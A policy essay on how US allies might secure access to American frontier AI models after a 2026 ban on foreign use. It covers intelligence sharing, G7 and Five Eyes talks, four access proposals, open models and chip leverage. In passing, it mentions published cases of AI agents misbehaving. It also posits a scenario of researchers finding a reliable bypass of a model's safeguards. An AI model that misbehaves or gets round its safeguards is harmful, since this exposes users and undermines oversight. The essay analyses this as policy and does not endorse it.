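The Australian Signals Directorate notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June, almost 80% more than the year before, according to *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026). In May it alerted 340 organisations to flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites. Recipients knew which product to examine, and the alert led to the confirmation of more than 60 incidents, roughly one for every six organisations warned.

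By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Publication helps researchers, but a victim needs to be told privately long before that. If the incident reports that the White House's AI task force demanded in October go only to Washington, an ally would still depend on an American official to tell it about a break-in at its own ministry.

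### A warning, a report, a patch or the model

| What the ally receives | What it can do | What it still lacks | What an attacker gains from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Check logs, isolate a named product, speed up planned repairs | Proof, and often a way to decide what to repair first | A hint about where to look |
| Technical report | Verify the claim, detect attacks, look for the same fault elsewhere | The means to search for different faults | Much of what is needed for an attack, until repairs are complete |
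| Patch | Close the flaw | Knowledge of whether somebody has already used it | A comparison of old and new code that shows where the flaw was |
| Model | Search its own systems and ask its own questions | Engineers to make the repairs, and certainty of continued access | The ability to search many other systems |

The December warning was more useful than most vague warnings because a remedy already existed. NIST had published the new standards before the AI companies found the weaknesses, so a bank could start replacing its encryption without knowing what was wrong with it. If a bank is warned about an ordinary software flaw before there is a patch, it may have to either switch off the service or keep running it and risk an attack.

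The case for keeping the technical report secret was also unusually strong, because replacing an encryption method takes years, while a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. A leaked attack would stay useful throughout that time, and would also work against traffic recorded earlier.

This reason applies less to the names of the algorithms. Publishing them would show hostile states which algorithms to target with their own models, but the agencies that set allied encryption standards need the names to decide which systems to replace first. Washington could give each agency the names and let a few security-cleared mathematicians from allied countries check the proof together. The mathematicians could then vouch for the finding without taking home a copy of the proof.

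Access to a restricted model might not have helped an ally as much as the table suggests. The December findings came from models that neither company had released. Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could prevent an allied agency with an approved account from using the model to check the algorithms its government depends on.

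### What the first holder can keep back

Sharing a model's findings is much safer for the supplier than sharing access, and the United States could brief 50 governments without giving any of them an account. If a briefing leaks, attackers learn about the weaknesses it describes, whereas a stolen account lets them look for new ones until somebody closes it.

But those governments cannot choose what to ask the model next. The NSA and the companies may have little reason to examine a curve that only Germans use. An ally also cannot tell whether a vague briefing reflects caution, ignorance or a wish to withhold something useful.

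The last possibility worries Europeans because the NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026) relays a Politico report that European experts fear dependence on US intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites Axios, which described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime". The administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The developers' message in Constantin's title also told the agency about a possible future ability, which is more useful to a spy than news of an existing one that everybody is rushing to block.

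The NSA has publicly urged the whole world to change its encryption, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to keep reading foreign messages. But changing encryption does not protect messages the agency has already recorded, and only people who know the details can judge how many of those it might one day read.

The NSA has kept a flaw secret for too long before. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In May, criminals used the leaked tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Many hospitals had not installed the patch, so the NSA was not solely to blame, but it had chosen for years not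 to warn them about the flaw.

### Joint warnings and a clearinghouse

On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned organisations to act at once against AI-assisted attacks, because assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) lists the Australian Signals Directorate among the signatories. A joint text gives each agency a say in the wording and reaches companies that would never receive a classified briefing, but it can't identify flaws in a particular company's equipment, such as a water company's pumps.

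The warning came ten days after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. So when the other four governments told their hospitals and banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, the United States was keeping some of the best defensive tools from them.

In July the United States launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Such a body is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates and get each report to somebody who can repair the flaw. This would suit the many findings from AI models, since several companies' scans may turn up the same flaw. It is unclear whether allied governments take part. A full member could ask for an early repair to a product that its hospitals use but American hospitals do not. An ally that receives only the published results will learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

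## Proposals for standing allied access

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on 15 June 2026, three days after the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Around the opening dinner, delegates discussed an exemption from this ban with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, cite diplomats who described a plan to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban. The partners could be countries or companies.

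The talks produced no agreement on access. In their joint statement on growth, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's risks and opportunities, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted, none of them about access to models. He described a looser arrangement, a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about cyber risks. Ministers were to finish the work in September.

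Macron also expected access to widen within weeks. He argued that this was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Access did widen, but only because Lutnick lifted the ban for everyone on 30 June, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. No G7 government appears to have published a list of trusted partners since.

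"Trusted partner" is also a title under Executive Order 14409, the US order on voluntary testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the title has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible. One suggested remedy is for NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function. That would suit a grid operator, whose best case for access to a model is that it protects the grid.

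The Five Eyes countries went slightly further in August, when their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney and promised to work more closely with industry. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) gives the aim as "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". The text contains no deadline, list of models or right of appeal, and does not specify who would get access. The ministers who agreed to it are responsible for borders, policing and domestic security, whereas the June ban came from the Commerce Department.

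Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so Britain's AISI did not get it. The ministers' discussion of which model characteristics should bring extra government scrutiny may have been more useful. If five governments used the same test for a dangerous model, each could at least predict when the others would want to restrict one.

### Pax Silica

The United States has made firmer agreements about hardware through Pax Silica, its effort to secure the supply chains for AI and critical minerals with friendly countries. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in April that Sweden and Greece had joined but the EU had not. The EU and several European governments signed in late June, while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

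In August, the State Department started a programme under Pax Silica to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports a proposed $250 million fund, but it is unclear who will pay for it and monitor it.

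Joining does not seem to have given any signatory earlier access to a model. The EU signed in June, but its cybersecurity agency still waited until September for Mythos 5. The United States can make deals with whole countries, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) shows. That deal allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. A similar deal on hosted models would be harder to keep, because the United States would have to honour it again with every new version.

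### Four designs and a Friday evening

Several proposals for a lasting arrangement come from outside government. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, wants a working group of American and European officials. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a permanent US agency with graduated powers. Leicht's *Cut Off* proposes that allies offer sites and energy for data centres in return for contractual access. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a programme in which allied governments and companies would build frontier models together.

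| Proposal | Who decides | Who is eligible | What happens after a leak | What binds Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group (German Marshall Fund) | Each government, after talks | The EU and the US, then other partners with a hold on the chip supply chain | Unspecified; partners would agree common access standards | Political embarrassment |
| US agency (Rasser) | The agency, under powers from Congress | All frontier developers face review; allied test bodies can win recognition; users gain no right to a model | Unspecified, but its graduated remedies could apply | A statute, deadlines and the courts |
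| Energy for access (Leicht) | The supplier and the ally, by contract | Countries with power and sites to offer | The contract would have to say; importers should secure their data centres first | Lobbying by US companies with money at risk |
| Joint programme (Belfield) | Washington, after informing or consulting allies | Allied democracies that contribute, and bodies they license | Monitoring of licensed bodies, with no stated penalty | Terms agreed on joining, and allies' freedom to leave |

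Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, researchers show officials a reliable way around the safeguards of a commercially available model. A grid operator in Belgium, where it is midnight, is using a less restricted version of the same model, hosted in the United States. The operator is not suspected of any wrongdoing and has repaired 10 of the 30 serious flaws it has found.

An order like June's would cut off the operator's access that night, perhaps for weeks. The cutoff would do little to contain the bypass and would leave 20 known flaws in the software that runs the grid.

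### A transatlantic working group

The German Marshall Fund would attach its proposed group to a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the EU promised to pursue in their 2025 Turnberry trade deal. Under such an agreement, each side would accept the other's security checks. The group would settle disputes over AI export controls before they did wider damage. The fund rejects the existing international export-control bodies for this purpose because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

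A US-EU group would be faster, but it would still need consensus, and the EU has 27 member states. In April, CERRE considered a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible and favoured smaller steps. One such step was under way by early July, when, Axios reports, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope, level and frequency of a technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman said the EU's own laws were "not up for negotiation".

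In the Friday case, the Commerce Department acts alone and the Belgian operator stops work that night. The group could hold a call on Saturday but could not reverse the order. To be useful, it would have to agree months earlier on a list of essential operators that any future order would exempt. Lutnick's second letter in June contained such a list, but it came two weeks after the ban.

### A US agency with graduated powers

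Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wants Congress to create the agency and to write a new emergency power for it. The agency would match its remedy to the danger:

1. For a narrow bypass, it could require a patch and monitoring.
2. For a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, it could narrow access and require more logging.
3. For a dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass, it could impose temporary restrictions and controlled access.
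4. For an acute threat to national security, it could issue an emergency order and start a classified review.

When a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours to check it. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from a 30-day pre-release review.

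The Belgian operator does fairly well under this plan because it can keep working during the emergency review, which has to finish by 6 p.m. on Monday. It can probably continue afterwards, since the third remedy leaves room for vetted users. But Rasser's temporary order comes after the review, so attackers could also use the bypass all weekend unless the developer stopped them. To prevent this, the agency would need the power to pause the public version on Friday night while vetted defenders stayed connected.

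The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, when the ban lasted 18 days. The improvement would come from the milder remedies, but officials could still choose the harshest one or decide that "controlled access" meant access for Americans only. Congress could forbid restrictions based on nationality alone, but it would also have to stop the Commerce Department from using its existing export powers to impose them. Otherwise, a secretary could bypass the agency with another private letter.

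The agency would also need funding. Rasser would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Proposals for a properly equipped centre range from about $84 million to $100 million a year, a small sum compared with the cost of a single frontier model.

Rasser's plan for allies starts with mutual recognition of security tests, then moves to common test standards, and leaves aligning export controls as a distant goal. This order makes sense for testers, but the grid operator needs export controls aligned first, because they are what would end its access.

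### Energy in return for access

Leicht's proposal responds to a shortage of computing power. Serving a frontier model to one more country uses chips that a developer could use for other customers, so a country willing to pay may still not get access. Leicht therefore proposes that allies offer American cloud companies good terms for data centres, including cheap or guaranteed electricity, in exchange for a contractual promise of access to frontier models at all times.

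If the supplier broke the promise, the ally could cut the power and leave the investor with an idle data centre. If the US government forced the supplier to break it, American companies with money at stake would lobby to restore access.

A rough calculation shows how much the ally might have to offer. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a subsidy of $20 per megawatt-hour would cost the ally about $175 million a year. Belfield's estimates put the cost of a cluster that size at $10 billion or more. If a cut-off made the whole investment worthless, the subsidy would cover the investor's expected loss only if the chance of a cut-off was below about 1.75% a year. After June 2026, many investors would assume a higher risk than that. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match the risk and is optimistic that the two sides can agree on a price.

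The threat also falls on the wrong party, because neither the company that makes the model nor the cloud company that may own the data centre can overrule the Commerce Department. The supplier would probably insist on a clause excusing it from any service that US law forbids.

If Washington issues an order on Friday, the supplier complies and the Belgian operator loses access within hours. The ally can threaten to cut the data centre's power on Monday, but lobbying takes days or weeks, and a shutdown would also hurt local customers. The contract works much better if the developer finds the fault and no government intervenes, because it could then require the developer to keep vetted operators connected during the repair or provide an older model within the hour.

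### A joint programme among allies

Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and a private contractor. Each partner's tier in that programme reflects how much it paid and affects how soon it gets the aircraft. For AI, the members would be democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some EU states, and the main chip and AI companies. They would begin with a pilot AI model and pay for each larger one only if the last had gone well.

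The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Washington would make the final decisions, because voting or consensus could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. Allies would agree terms before joining, could object later and could always withdraw. Belfield expects the possibility of withdrawal to restrain Washington, since a programme that depends on allied money and chips needs most of its members to stay.

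The programme could host the finished model centrally for allies, but Washington could then disconnect an allied operator about as easily as it could today. Alternatively, the programme could send the weights to a licensed body in each country, which would run the model for local users. Belfield compares this second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to supervised power stations.

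With licensed weights, a Belgian body could block ordinary users within minutes and leave the grid operator connected. The US government could demand a shutdown under the licence but could not carry one out from abroad. Of the four proposals, only this one gives the ally control over shutdown. It also means that every member country would have a copy of the weights to guard.

The programme is the hardest of the four to start. Belfield compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities, and ranks it first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. Estimates from 2024 put the cumulative investment for a frontier model by 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. American developers have since built frontier models and found investors on their own, so they have less reason to join.

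### Building national models

A country with its own frontier model would not need any of these arrangements. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training one such model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Belfield estimates that the computers cost about ten times as much as the training run, and a developer has to spend more on each generation.

France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have together invested billions of dollars in domestic AI, but none has matched the leading American or Chinese models. In Leicht's view, even the most ambitious projects aim at the computing capacity America had a year earlier. A struggling national project can also do harm, because ministers who have paid for it keep waiting for results and may push hospitals and companies to use its weaker product.

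A weaker model is much easier to justify as a reserve, because the US government could not switch it off. Leicht suggests that European countries could share one developer, such as France's Mistral, as a joint fallback. The centre in Sydney would rather Australia spent its money on minerals, data centres and specialised training data, where it has more to offer.

### Open and Chinese models

Downloading an open-weight model gives an ally much of the same protection without the cost of training, though the ally still has to pay for chips and engineers. By AISI's measure, the ally would be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The German Marshall Fund reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

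An open model may be good enough to get the Belgian operator through the weekend. The operator has already found its 30 flaws, and writing and testing repairs for the last 20 is probably easier than finding new ones. If its engineers have practised the switch, they could be working again within an hour or two. An open model is less suitable for finding subtle flaws before an attacker does, because the attacker can download it too.

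Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that reliance on China would be deeper and harder to contest than reliance on America. This is true of a Chinese-hosted service but less so of a downloaded model, which Beijing cannot withdraw. A downloaded model could still contain hidden faults, so the operator should test every repair and keep the model off the internet.

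The supply of new versions is less certain. Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best work once other countries depend on it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule also limits these developers' ability to rent advanced chips abroad, which could delay the models that allies would fall back on.

Chatham House thinks middle powers can either align with a superpower or coordinate among themselves, and that only coordination gives them real influence. A shared, tested open model would be a cheap way to begin coordinating.

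### Can allies bargain with chips?

American developers depend on foreign companies too. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Japanese, German and South Korean firms supply other essential parts. Belfield notes that many steps in this chain have only one to three suppliers. The German Marshall Fund concludes that no export-control regime for frontier AI can work without these countries.

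An embargo would be a bad answer to a cut-off, however. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a ban on new machines might take years to hurt the United States, whereas the grid operator would lose its model in an evening. ASML would lose sales, and a smaller supply of chips would also leave allied customers with less computing power. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence against China. The Chicago Policy Review points out that the more Washington fears an embargo, the harder it will try to make the equipment at home.

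Allies can use this position more effectively before a crisis. The Netherlands and Japan already limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and those limits matter a great deal to Washington. They could offer to continue or tighten them in return for written terms on model access. Countries with neither chips nor spare energy would need to negotiate as a group, or they would get only the access that remained.

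### The American case for discretion

The United States has good reasons to limit what it promises allies. Officials cannot foresee all of next year's dangers, and the evidence against a user may be secret. A rival can also gain strength by copying or distilling a frontier model. According to the Chicago Policy Review, the provider of a hosted model, unlike the seller of a weapon, keeps control after the customer has it. This makes the model safer to share. If Washington had to guarantee permanent access, it would probably admit fewer allies.

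Allies have more reason to fear another use of this discretion, as leverage in unrelated disputes. Leicht expects an American government to use access this way, as the Trump administration has done with trade and intelligence. President Trump told Axios that America was "leading everybody by a lot", and a government that believes this will see little need to limit its own discretion. But customers will leave if it uses this power too often, as Macron argued at Evian.

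Washington could keep the power to suspend allied access immediately, but have to give reasons and limit how long the suspension lasts. An allied framework proposed in the Chicago Policy Review would reserve withdrawal for emergencies. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents, control their own users and limit onward transfers.

Such a framework should treat a suspect user differently from a faulty model. If someone in Moscow had the Belgian operator's password, the US government should be able to suspend the account within minutes and explain why later. If the safeguards on the public version were at fault, the operator could keep its access for a fixed period, say 14 days, with closer logging and no new users. The operator would then know on Friday night that it had two weeks to repair the other 20 flaws.
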